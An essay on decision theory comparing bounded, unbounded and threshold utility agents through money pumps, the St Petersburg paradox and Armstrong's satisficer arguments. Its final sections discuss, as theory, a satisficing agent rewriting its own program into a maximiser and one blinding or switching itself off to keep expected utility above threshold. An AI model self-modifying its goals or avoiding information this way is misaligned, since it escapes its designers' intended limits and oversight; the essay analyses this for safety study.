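An agent with constant absolute risk aversion is never indifferent between two different amounts of money. Even when it has $1,000, another dollar raises its utility slightly, by less than a millionth of the distance from 0 to the utility ceiling, so it would not give that dollar away for nothing.

An agent that wants ten paperclips and has twelve does have ties, because its utility is 1 whether it keeps its two spares or gives them away. Like the agent with a thousand, it may give them away for nothing or refuse. If it gives them away, it loses nothing by its own preferences, even though it looks exploited.

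If utility is the probability of meeting a target, the difference in utility between twelve paperclips and ten is the probability that the target is eleven or twelve. This agent assigns that zero probability, so it values twelve no more than ten. An onlooker who thinks two paperclips have been wasted is applying a different utility function.

The agent's indifference to extra paperclips applies only to final outcomes, when nothing more can go wrong. Before then, it keeps spares in case some break, as a sensible person would. If each paperclip has a 1% chance of breaking before the agent needs it, ten paperclips all survive with probability 90.4%, while at least ten out of twelve survive with probability 99.98%, so the agent refuses to give the two spares away. An agent that is never quite certain of having its ten always has some use for another spare.

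If the designers of such an agent dislike the remaining ties, they can settle them by adding a small second concern to the same utility function:

U = s + 0.01k.

Here s is 1 if the agent ends with at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and k is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the second concern. Coherence allows k to rise with the number of spares, in which case the agent keeps both, or to measure how tidy the agent's desk is, in which case it may prefer to get rid of them.

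U still assigns each outcome a single number, so the proof above applies and all four axioms hold. Its average is the probability of success plus 0.01 times the average of k. The second concern can therefore outweigh at most one percentage point of the chance of success. If any two available options have either the same chance of success or chances more than one percentage point apart, the agent behaves exactly as if its ten paperclips had absolute priority.

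When the differences are smaller, the agent will trade some chance of making ten paperclips for a higher k. It prefers a 99.5% chance of ten paperclips with k at 1 to certain success with k at 0, because 1.005 is more than 1. Reducing the weight on k from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes such trades rarer, but only a weight of zero rules them out, and that brings back the ties. An agent that gave its first goal absolute priority and used the second only to break ties would violate Continuity.

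The second concern can also supply the margin that a money-pump argument needs. The agent is still no easier to exploit, even over a series of offers, because it maximises the expected value of a single utility function.

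## Whether coherence forbids a ceiling or requires one

The proof that an agent with a capped utility satisfies the four axioms does not use the cap, so it also covers an agent without one, as long as every lottery has a finite number of outcomes. For example, a paperclip maximiser's utility might be the number of paperclips. Each finite lottery has a largest prize, so its average is finite, and the maximiser can rank all such lotteries by their averages. No finite series of trades between them can money-pump it, for the same reason that none can money-pump the agent that wants ten.

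Economists who model consumers often also assume non-satiation, which means the agent wants more of some good however much it already has. This is a claim about tastes, and none of the four axioms implies it.

Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes do distinguish the two kinds of agent. An agent already faces such a lottery if it can't name a largest number of paperclips it might end up with.

### A ticket with no fair price

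A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2^n, the prize has utility 2^n. For the paperclip maximiser, the prize is two paperclips with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 with money as the prize, and it became famous as the St Petersburg paradox.

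Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reach the same difficulty without relying on an infinite average, which might only mean that the formula has stopped working. If the lottery is cut off after k tosses and pays nothing when heads hasn't come up by then, its average payout is exactly k paperclips. The full lottery always pays at least as much as the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so the maximiser prefers it to k paperclips, whatever k is. A ticket for the full lottery is therefore better than anything it can pay out. No possible outcome is exactly as good as the ticket, even if an infinitely good prize is added to the scale, because that prize would be better than a ticket certain to pay a finite amount.

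This breaks Continuity. The maximiser prefers the ticket to 1,000 paperclips, and 1,000 paperclips to none, so Continuity requires some small chance of the ticket to be worse than a sure 1,000. But even a one-in-a-million chance is better. If we cut the lottery off after two billion tosses, it averages two billion paperclips, and a one-in-a-million chance of that averages 2,000. The same holds for any probability above zero if the cutoff is late enough.

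Making each extra dollar worth less than the last doesn't guarantee that a gamble has a finite value. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed a logarithmic utility for money, which gives the original ticket a finite value. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the problem returns if the prizes grow faster (recounted in Muller and Marwala, 2019, *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*). If prize n is e^(2^n) dollars, its logarithm is 2^n and the average utility is infinite again.

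A ceiling does stop this. Forethought's function, 1 − exp(−0.01w), makes a ticket that pays $2^n worth almost exactly $7. But the function has no floor, so the problem returns for losses. Each further $69.31 of debt doubles the exponential term. If a lottery gives a 1/2^n chance of a debt of n × $69.31 for each positive integer n, the average debt is only about $139, but the expected utility is infinitely negative. The agent would accept any fixed debt to avoid that lottery. To keep every expected utility finite, a utility function needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

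### Paying not to hear the result

Russell and Isaacs use the ticket to build a money pump. Lin values money linearly, with no limit, and holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger will soon meet her to tell her what A has won, and will then let her pay $100 to swap it for B, a ticket for the same game played with a different coin. She can pay $50 now to cancel the meeting.

Suppose Lin meets the stranger and learns that A has won $16. B is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she pays the $100 and swaps. She would do the same however much A had won, so she can work out in advance that going to the meeting means ending up with B minus $100. Before the meeting, A and B have the same chances, so she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100 and pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have kept A for free by going and refusing the swap.

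Lin's preferences require her to take each step, so the pump is forcing, and she minds the loss because every dollar matters to her. An agent that values the ticket at $7 would never pay $100 for a swap, so it can safely learn the result.

Russell and Isaacs trace the trouble to a principle that Lin violates. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another in every possible case, and better in some case, then it is better overall. Savage's Sure Thing Principle, the counterpart of Independence in his theory, covers finitely many cases, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to a countable infinity of them. Lin prefers B given any outcome of A, and prefers A given any outcome of B, so the extended principle would require her to prefer each to the other, which is impossible.

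They support the infinite version with the arguments others use for the finite one: people who violate the principle choose dominated plans and pay to avoid information. Neither argument depends on the number of cases. They remark that before you look out of the window, there is no finite list of what you might see. I think this is persuasive, but only to people who already accept the finite principle, because anyone who defends resolute choice against the standard pumps can defend Lin in the same way.

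A utility function with a floor and a ceiling satisfies the infinite principle. An agent can also satisfy it by treating one good as infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs show that the principle rules out an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some fixed baseline.

### Two short proofs

Savage's theory allows options with infinitely many outcomes from the start, and its axioms imply that utility is bounded. Peter Fishburn published this result in 1970, and Kenneth Arrow reached a similar one from related axioms at about the same time.

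Savage's seventh axiom implies that if an option is at least as good as every outcome another option could have, it is at least as good as that other option. Suppose utility has no upper limit. Then we can build a St Petersburg ticket S, and a second ticket S⁺ that is the same except that its first prize is raised from 2 to 3. S is better than every prize S⁺ can pay, so by the seventh axiom S is at least as good as S⁺. But S⁺ is S with one prize improved, so by the Sure Thing Principle S⁺ is better than S. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. A similar argument shows that it must have a lower limit.

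Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gets a contradiction from much less. He assumes no utility function, and neither Completeness nor Transitivity. Let X₀ be some baseline outcome, and suppose there is an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. Each outcome, starting with X₀, is worse than an even chance of the next one and X₀. Now consider the lottery

½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

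Suppose we replace each outcome in the lottery with the 50–50 gamble that is better than it, so that X₀ becomes ½X₀ + ½X₁, X₁ becomes ½X₀ + ½X₂, and so on. This improves every part of the lottery, so by a dominance principle for infinite mixtures it improves the whole. But when we multiply out the probabilities, X₀ again has probability ½, X₁ has ¼, X₂ has ⅛, and so on. The new lottery is the same as the original, so the argument implies that the lottery is better than itself.

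Several readers of the post preferred to give up the dominance principle or to exclude lotteries like this one. An agent could have an unbounded utility function and still get finite averages if it considered huge prizes unlikely enough. Christiano answers that a realistic agent should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg lottery, which makes every option infinitely good.

The Solomonoff prior, a well-known way of assigning probabilities, has this problem. It gives a hypothesis less probability the longer the program needed to describe it. A program can specify a number m in about log m bits, so its probability falls roughly as 1/m, while the value of the universe it describes can grow much faster than m. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* uses this to argue that expected utility diverges.

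In a comment under the post, Christiano quotes an older reply to such arguments: "The utility function is not up for grabs." On this view, a paradox gives someone who loves life without limit no reason to love it less. He partly agrees, and says that someone committed to unbounded utilities might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. But the reply protects limited goals just as well, because an agent that wants only ten paperclips can use it to defend that goal.

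### Infinitely many bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) retells it with Bill Gates as the victim and his utility measured in dollars. Someone offers Gates an endless list of bets on a coin that will be tossed until it lands tails.

| | First tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
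|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 |
| All bets together | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Bet 1 also loses $1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero. Every bet is favourable, with an expected gain of $1.50 on the first, $0.25 on the second and $0.125 on the third, and the gains on the whole list add up to $2. But if Gates takes them all, he is certain to lose $1. After the first bet, a win is half as likely as a loss, so it has to be more than twice as large, and the next bet's loss has to be larger still. So the stakes must at least double each time, which is impossible if utility has both a ceiling and a floor.

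Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Dutch books prove nothing when there are infinitely many bets. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden, and she values staying there more than any amount of apple. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she follows this reasoning she takes them all and loses the Garden. If she chooses all at once, she should pick some large finite number of pieces. If she chooses piece by piece, can't bind herself, and believes that no choice affects the later ones, they hold that she is rational to take every piece and that she loses the Garden because of her inability to commit.

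There is only one apple, so Eve's utility can be bounded, and she still does badly. I think this is a good reason not to blame McGee's result on unbounded utility alone. But Eve's case doesn't excuse Lin. As Russell and Isaacs point out, Lin has only a few plans to choose from, and the plan that beats hers is not itself dominated. If she is blameless because she can't control her later self, then so is everyone caught by an ordinary finite money pump.

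Gustafsson also has to deal with infinite series of offers, since they seem to make people exploitable even when their preferences are good. In his example, an exploiter keeps offering you more money. You may stop at any time and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. More is better at every step, so it seems you should never stop. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require this. If you knew that you would accept every later offer, you would refuse the first, because accepting it would mean paying the fee.

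He tentatively suggests that you keep what you started with, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. You then miss a sure gain, but nobody has exploited you, and he counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. An agent that needs only ten paperclips can handle a series like this more easily, since it can stop at ten and lose nothing.

Gustafsson's answer doesn't transfer directly to McGee's bets, because refusing one of them doesn't end the series. If Gates expects to take all the others, refusing the first means losing $4 instead of $1 if the first toss lands tails. Like Eve, he does better by accepting each offer, given that he will accept the rest.

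### The price of a ceiling

The strongest case for unbounded utility comes from how a ceiling affects ordinary-looking choices. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps you have a chance of less than one in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and you die that night.

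If every swap is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, a large enough payoff at that probability is better than the sure one. They call a theory timid if it sometimes lets you refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They prove that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory that maximises expected utility is reckless about good outcomes if its utility has no ceiling, and timid about them if it has one.

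You could also give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the first is better than the last. Those preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works on them.

Forethought's function gives a numerical example of timidity when applied to years of life instead of dollars. The first three tickets have expected utilities of 0.010, 0.095 and 0.631. The ticket offering 1,000 years with probability 0.997 has an expected utility of 0.9970. The next ticket has a probability of 0.9960, so its expected utility can't exceed 0.9960, whether it offers 10,000 years or 10^80. The agent therefore stops at 1,000 years and won't accept another 0.1 percentage points of risk for any longer life.

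Changing the scale of the function only moves the point where this happens. Beckstead and Thomas give a starker case, in which the value of 10^10 happy years is very close to the ceiling. You choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid agent may well choose the first bet to avoid a 50% chance of the extra second.

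Their other objection is that if the total value of all good lives has a ceiling, saving people now may be worth almost nothing because a great many people flourished long ago in another galaxy. Hayden Wilkinson makes a similar point in defending recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He argues that it seems absurd for events in ancient Egypt to affect which of today's gambles is better.

Recklessness is hard to accept too. According to Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded because otherwise some prize would justify giving up a long and happy life for an arbitrarily small chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas add that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. They also use recklessness to build a generalised St Petersburg gamble without assuming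 expected utility theory, so rejecting that theory doesn't avoid the problem.

The objections to timidity are that its preferences can be implausible, not that they expose an agent to a money pump. An agent with a floor and a ceiling can refuse the devil's fourth swap and still satisfy every axiom discussed here, including the infinite ones. Beckstead and Thomas say that whether the preferences are implausible depends on the good. A ceiling does seem hard to defend for the number of lives saved, but if a job takes ten paperclips, it isn't odd to prefer a 99.7% chance of ten to a 99.6% chance of a million.

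### Wanting more beneath a ceiling

The claim that coherence implies an unbounded objective may mean that a coherent agent's utility has no upper limit. The coherence axioms allow both bounded and unbounded utility if every lottery has finitely many outcomes. Once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes, the natural ways of strengthening the axioms count against unbounded utility, though a defender of unbounded utility can reject the stronger axioms or restrict which lotteries they cover.

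The claim may instead be that a coherent agent always wants more of something. The ten-paperclip agent is a counterexample, but a ceiling on utility does not by itself produce an agent like that. If the utility of n paperclips is n/(n + 1), it stays below 1, as the arguments for boundedness require, but the agent still prefers a million and one paperclips to a million. Arntzenius and colleagues describe someone with this kind of utility for years of life. God allows this person to choose any finite lifespan, and every choice is worse than some longer one.

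Such an agent would keep making paperclips as long as it had wire and no other use for it. The ceiling limits only the risks it would take to get more. With a million paperclips already safe, it would refuse a gamble with a one-in-500,000 chance of losing them all, however many it could win.

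## Accepting anything above an expected-utility threshold

An agent with a ceiling on its utility still looks for the option with the highest expected utility. An agent with a threshold rule instead accepts any lottery L whose expected utility V(L) reaches a fixed level, and it treats all the lotteries it accepts as equally choiceworthy. For example, if its utility is the number of paperclips, with no ceiling, and the level is 10, it accepts any lottery with an expected yield of at least 10 paperclips.

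*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) uses this rule to model the people who must all approve an AI system before its release. Each person accepts a lottery over the possible deployments exactly when its expected utility, on that person's own scale, meets their minimum standard.

To test the rule against the axioms, we have to turn it into a ranking. The simplest ranking has two classes. Every acceptable lottery is better than every unacceptable one, and the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries in the same class. So it prefers L to M exactly when

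V(L) ≥ 10 > V(M).

### A threshold on the average, not on the outcome

People easily confuse this agent with the step-utility agent, which maximises its chance of ending up with at least ten paperclips. The reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* who proposed a step utility thought it exactly equivalent to Armstrong's rule. Another reader expected a satisficer to prefer 20 paperclips for certain to a 90% chance of an astronomically large number, but Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent between these options because both meet its threshold.

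The two agents can even have opposite preferences. Compare a 90% chance of ten paperclips with a 12% chance of a hundred, where the agent otherwise gets none. The first lottery averages nine paperclips and the second averages twelve, so the threshold agent accepts the second and rejects the first. The step-utility agent much prefers the first, because it offers a 90% chance of success instead of 12%.

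Because the threshold applies after the averaging, the proof that expected-utility maximisers satisfy the axioms doesn't cover this rule.

### Two ways of breaking Independence

Suppose an agent accepts any option whose expected utility is above a threshold between 6 and 12. It is indifferent between sure payoffs of 12 and 40, since both are acceptable. Mixing each payoff with an even chance of nothing lowers their expected utilities to 6 and 20, so the agent accepts only the second. Mixing both options with the same third option therefore turns the agent's indifference into a preference.

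Mixing in another outcome can also remove a preference. The agent prefers 12 to 5, because 12 passes the threshold and 5 does not. An even chance of 12 or 100 has an expected utility of 56, and an even chance of 5 or 100 has one of 52.5. Both pass, so the agent has no preference between them.

No agent that sorts all lotteries into just two ranks can satisfy Independence. If A is better than B, Independence requires a 50/50 lottery between A and B to rank strictly between them, so there must be a third rank.

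The other three axioms hold. Completeness holds because any two lotteries are either in the same class or in different ones, and Transitivity holds because the two classes have a fixed order. Continuity applies only when L is better than M and M is better than N. That requires three classes, and the agent has only two, so it cannot violate Continuity.

The first pattern can be quite sensible. In an example from Choo and colleagues, a stakeholder assigns utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 to three deployments and accepts any option with an average utility of at least 0.6. Either of the first two deployments is therefore acceptable on its own. If half the cases go to the third deployment, the average falls to 0.6 when the other half go to the first and 0.4 when they go to the second, so the stakeholder accepts only the mixture with the first.

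A stakeholder can approve several lotteries without being indifferent among them. Choo and colleagues suggest interpreting the threshold as the value of whatever would otherwise be deployed. A stakeholder who accepts anything at least that good can still prefer some acceptable lotteries to others, and can satisfy all four axioms. The violation of Independence comes from adding the claim that all acceptable lotteries are equally good.

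### Three versions of Independence

Gustafsson distinguishes three versions of Independence. In each, you mix X and Y with the same third lottery Z in the same proportion.

- Weak version: if you prefer X to Y, you do not prefer the mixture with Y to the mixture with X.
- Strong version: if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer the mixture with X to the mixture with Y.
- Two-way version: X is at least as good as Y exactly when the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y.

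The weak version only forbids reversing a preference. The strong version also forbids losing a preference, and the two-way version forbids gaining one where you were indifferent. Together with the other three axioms, the strong version is enough to prove that you maximise expected utility.

The weak version of Independence does not imply the strong version, even when combined with the other three axioms. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, shows this with an invented theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling". A lottery's value is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but a 50–50 lottery between either of them and a cancelling outcome has a value of zero. The theory therefore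 violates the strong version, although it satisfies the weak version and the other three axioms.

Gustafsson calls this theory implausible and uses it only as a counterexample. The threshold rule has the same combination of properties, but people have seriously proposed it.

In his pump for the weak version, you prefer A to B, but you prefer a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. You hold the toss between B and C. An exploiter offers to let you keep it for a small payment, due whichever way the coin lands. If you refuse and the coin gives you B, the exploiter will offer to swap it for A.

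You would accept A at that point because you prefer it to B, so refusing the first offer leaves you with a toss between A and C. You would rather have the toss between B and C, even after the small payment, so you pay. But you could have kept the original toss for free by refusing both offers.

This pump works only if the agent reverses a preference, which the threshold agent never does. If it prefers X to Y, then X has the higher expected utility. Mixing each with Z narrows the gap but leaves the X mixture ahead. The agent would prefer the Y mixture only if that mixture met the threshold and the X mixture didn't, which is impossible because the Y mixture has the lower expected utility.

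For the same reason, the agent cannot have the preferences in the Allais paradox, the best-known challenge to Independence. The economist Maurice Allais noticed that many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89% of cases, where both options give $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Gustafsson gives a money pump against these preferences too. But whatever utilities the threshold agent assigns to the prizes, if the option with a chance of $5 million has the higher average utility in one choice, it also does in the other, so the agent cannot strictly prefer that option in only one of the choices and the alternative in the other.

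### The missing middle rank

For the strong version, Gustafsson derives a reversed preference from a lost one, then reuses his earlier money pump. A preference is lost if, for example, you prefer A to B but are indifferent between a coin toss for A or C and a coin toss for B or C.

1. If you prefer A to B, you do so by some margin. So there is a slightly worse version of A, called A⁻, that you still prefer to B.
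2. Replacing A with A⁻ makes the toss worse, so the toss for A or C is better than the toss for A⁻ or C.
3. You are indifferent between the tosses with A and B, so by Transitivity the toss for B or C is also better than the toss for A⁻ or C.
4. You now prefer A⁻ to B, but prefer the toss with B to the toss with A⁻, so the pump works.

Step 1 fails for the threshold agent if A is 12 paperclips, B is 5 and C is 100. The step requires an option that the agent considers worse than A and better than B. No such option exists, because the agent considers any payoff of 10 or more as good as A and any payoff below 10 as bad as B.

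The two-way version has the same problem. The agent is indifferent between 40 and 12 but prefers a coin toss for 40 or nothing to a coin toss for 12 or nothing. Gustafsson's derivation begins with a slightly worse version of the first toss that is still better than the second, so it again needs a rank between the two tosses.

The agent also escapes under a finer ranking, in which it prefers higher averages up to 10 and is indifferent above that. One of Armstrong's readers described this capped expectation. Eight paperclips are now worse than 12 and better than 5, so step 1 holds. But step 2 fails when the other prize is 100. A toss between 12 and 100 averages 56 and a toss between 8 and 100 averages 54, so the agent is indifferent between them.

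Gustafsson regards step 2 as acceptable even to people who dislike risk, since it requires only that a lottery get worse when one of its prizes does. That is a fair point against both rules, but it relies on the principle's plausibility. The agent can reject the principle without becoming vulnerable to a money pump.

### How a little interest in money changes this

The two-class agent has no use for more money once its expected utility is above the threshold, so an exploiter has little to take from it. Suppose we add a tie-breaker, so that between two lotteries in the same class the agent prefers the one that leaves it with more money on average.

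The agent has $100 and a ticket that gives it 5 paperclips if a coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. The exploiter announces two offers. Before the toss, the agent can pay ten cents to end the dealings and keep its ticket. If it refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will sell it seven more paperclips for a dollar.

After heads, the agent would buy, because 12 paperclips pass the threshold and 5 do not. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to an average of 56 paperclips and $99.50, while paying the ten cents leads to an average of 52.5 paperclips and $99.90. Both averages pass the threshold, so the agent chooses the option that leaves it more money and pays the ten cents. It could have kept the same ticket and the full $100 by refusing both offers.

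This is a forcing pump because the agent's preferences require every step, and the agent ends up worse off by its own ranking. The sum can also be larger. If the exploiter threatens to charge $100 for the seven paperclips, the agent will pay almost $50 beforehand to avoid the offer.

The tie-breaker supplies the missing rank by placing 12 paperclips with $99 below 12 with $100 and above 5 with $100. Giving money a small weight instead doesn't help. A small weight on a second concern was harmless for the step-utility agent because that agent still maximised the average of a single function. Here the main term is 1 if the average is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and that term is not itself the average of any function.

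The designers could count money as part of the utility that has to reach the threshold. That restores the two classes and removes this pump, but the agent is again indifferent to losing money as long as its expected utility still reaches the threshold. So the threshold rule is safe from forcing pumps if the agent cares only about reaching the threshold.

### Choosing a plan it ranked lower

Even the pure agent can end up following a plan it ranked lower. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent nothing on tails and a choice between 12 and 40 paperclips on heads. Before the toss, a plan to take the 12 averages 6 paperclips and a plan to take the 40 averages 20, so the agent prefers the second plan. But once the coin has landed heads, 12 and 40 are equally acceptable to the agent, so it may take the 12.

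In his 2020 article, Gustafsson relies on a principle that would condemn this, the Principle of Prospect Guidance, under which you never follow a plan when you prefer another available plan. In a tree of this shape, someone with a reversed preference prefers one plan before the toss and the opposite choice after it, so whatever they do violates the principle. Gustafsson concludes that such preferences are irrational, without appealing to a payment or an exploiter.

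The threshold agent can comply by taking the 40. More generally, in any finite series of choices it may always pick what a maximiser would. If any option clears the threshold, the one with the highest expected utility does, and if none does, they are all tied and the agent may pick any of them. If it chooses this way throughout, it follows the plan with the highest expected utility, and it ranks no available plan above that one. Its preferences therefore never force it to follow a worse plan.

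But they don't prevent it from doing so. If the agent has chosen the 40 paperclips, an exploiter can offer it 12 in exchange. The exploiter gains 28 if the agent agrees and loses nothing if it refuses. This is a non-forcing money pump. An agent that expects to end up with the 12 may pay before the toss to commit itself to the 40.

It isn't obvious that taking the 12 is a mistake. In *Instrumental rationality without separability*, Thoma (2018) argues that rationality in pursuing one's own ends permits more than expected utility theory does. Thoma's example is Frieda, who has Allais preferences. She initially prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But if she learns before choosing that the ticket drawn is one of the 11 that could win, she prefers and takes a sure $1 million over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

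Thoma argues that neither of two standards shows that Frieda's preferences are irrational, because each supports only one of the two requirements in the argument against her. Under the first standard, her preferences among the lotteries still open to her determine her ends, and she has done nothing wrong. Under the second, her preferences among the lotteries open at the outset still count, and she should have tried for the $5 million.

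Gustafsson replies that we can adopt both standards, since they never conflict for anyone who maximises expected utility. If Frieda's preferences make her violate one of them, that is a reason to think she is irrational. This reply is weaker against the threshold agent, which can meet both standards by taking the 40. It gives us grounds to criticise the agent for taking the 12, but not for having preferences that allow either choice.

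### Losing utility without losing by one's own ranking

Armstrong's case for maximising depends on how we measure a loss. When a reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer might sensibly avoid some risks a maximiser would take, Armstrong replied that this makes it a worse maximiser of expected utility. That is true, but the satisficer isn't trying to maximise expected utility.

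An agent that swaps a sure 40 paperclips for a sure 12 loses 28 units of utility, but it ranks the two outcomes equally because both pass its threshold. Now suppose that a fair coin toss gives it this choice on heads and nothing on tails. If it plans before the toss to take the 12 instead of the 40, its expected utility falls by 14 units, from 20 to 6. The agent ranks this plan as worse, because 20 passes the threshold and 6 fails. If tails gave 30 paperclips instead of none, expected utility would still fall by 14 units, from 35 to 21, but the agent would rank the two plans equally because both pass.

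One could object that the agent does care about the difference between 12 and 40 paperclips, because its answers reveal it. Choo and colleagues show how to recover a person's standard from accept-or-reject answers alone. You mix an option the person accepts with one they reject, and find the lowest probability of the acceptable option at which they still say yes. If the other option is getting nothing, the agent accepts a chance of 12 paperclips when the probability is at least 83.3%, and a chance of 40 when it is at least 25%. An observer can infer from these two answers that 40 paperclips count for three and a third times as much as 12.

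This is a better objection than any of the money pumps. If the difference between 12 and 40 matters to the agent, it is odd that it would take the 12 when it could have the 40, and if the difference doesn't matter, it is odd to let the larger number make up for a greater risk of getting nothing. In the second case, the agent would seem to have more reason to maximise its chance of getting enough, as the step-utility agent does.

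The rule's preferences also conflict with state-wise dominance, the principle that an option at least as good as another however things turn out is at least as good overall. Thoma notes that even most rivals of expected utility theory satisfy this principle. The agent ranks winning 12 and winning 40 equally, so by its own ranking a toss for 12 or nothing is as good as a toss for 40 or nothing whichever way the coin lands. Yet it accepts only the second toss.

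A defender can say that the agent cares about the lottery itself and wants its expected utility to be high enough. Thoma allows that attitudes to lotteries might be among an agent's ends, but points out that if we count them as ends in their own right, we can no longer justify even state-wise dominance as a general requirement. Someone could then prefer a certain loss to a gamble that always pays more, because they value knowing what they will get.

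### One choice at a time, or a whole policy

So far we have assumed that the agent applies its threshold afresh at each choice. It could instead apply the threshold once, to policies that cover every choice it might face, and then carry out any one that passes.

This agent cannot take the 12 after heads when tails gives nothing, because that policy averages only 6. In other cases, it has more freedom than an agent that applies the threshold at each choice. Suppose that tails gives 100 paperclips and heads gives a choice between 5 and 12. Taking the 5 averages 52.5 overall, and taking the 12 averages 56. Both averages are above the threshold, so the whole-policy agent may take either amount after heads. The other agent must take the 12, because 5 is below the threshold.

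Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any information. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* observes that a satisficer using this theory remains closer to a satisficer than to a maximiser, because several policies may meet its threshold and it can choose any of them.

The whole-policy agent also avoids the pump with the tie-breaker. Of the policies that pass, refusing both offers leaves it with the most money, so it does that and pays nothing. But if the coin lands heads, it must keep 5 paperclips even though it could get 12 for a dollar. This is resolute choice again, and Gustafsson would ask why the agent should stick to a policy when it now prefers to depart from it.

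The agent also has to decide when its policy begins. If it makes a new policy after every toss and treats earlier results as fixed, it is back to judging one choice at a time. But if it never starts over, it can still justify accepting very little today by counting prizes it might have won years ago.

A third possibility is to require that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. Armstrong saw a problem with this: bad news lowers expected utility, so once the agent had reached the threshold, it could make sure it stayed there by blinding itself or switching itself off.

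## Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser

An agent that applies its threshold separately to each choice can foresee that it will later settle for too little. It can prevent this if it can rewrite its own program or build the agent that will make the later choices. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that the easiest way to do so is often to become a maximiser.

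The argument compares two agents in the same position, one that maximises the expected value of a utility function U and one that only satisfices it. The maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes takes another. So unless other people punish an agent for being a maximiser,

E(U, if a maximiser decides) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer decides),

where E is the expected value. A maximiser can therefore expect to reach any level that the satisficer can. If the satisficer's plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it is less trouble to become a maximiser and leave the plan to that. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to ban every version of this move.

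One reader asked why a satisficer that already expects to do well enough would become a maximiser. Armstrong answered that it might not reach its threshold if it stayed a satisficer, whereas it would as a maximiser. Another reader gave the example of Sally, a game-show contestant with a threshold of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her average is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would turn down the nine and take the ten, averaging exactly nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

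### What binding is worth

The gap is wider in the earlier coin toss example, where the agent gets nothing on tails, chooses between 12 and 40 paperclips on heads, and has a threshold of 10. Before the toss, only the plan to take the 40 meets the threshold, because it averages 20 paperclips and the plan to take the 12 averages 6. If the agent expects to take the 12, it has reason to commit itself to taking the 40 before the toss.

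It would give up as much as 20 of the 40 paperclips to do so, since 20 on heads and none on tails still average 10. If it had to give up paperclips whichever way the coin landed, it would give up at most 10. A maximiser would give up none, because it would take the 40 anyway. A satisficer that gives up the full amount halves its expected utility but loses nothing by its own ranking.

This depends on what the agent expects to do after heads, when the 12 and the 40 are tied. If it takes the 40 with probability p, its average before the toss is 6 + 14p, which reaches 10 once p is at least 2/7. An agent that would break the tie by tossing a second coin already averages 13, so it doesn't need to bind itself.

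### A move the rule allows

A satisficer is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser if both would reach the threshold or if neither would. It prefers to convert only when the maximiser would reach the threshold and it would not. Even then, it has alternatives. In the coin case, it could commit itself to taking the 40 and change nothing else, or raise its threshold to 20 if the coin lands heads.

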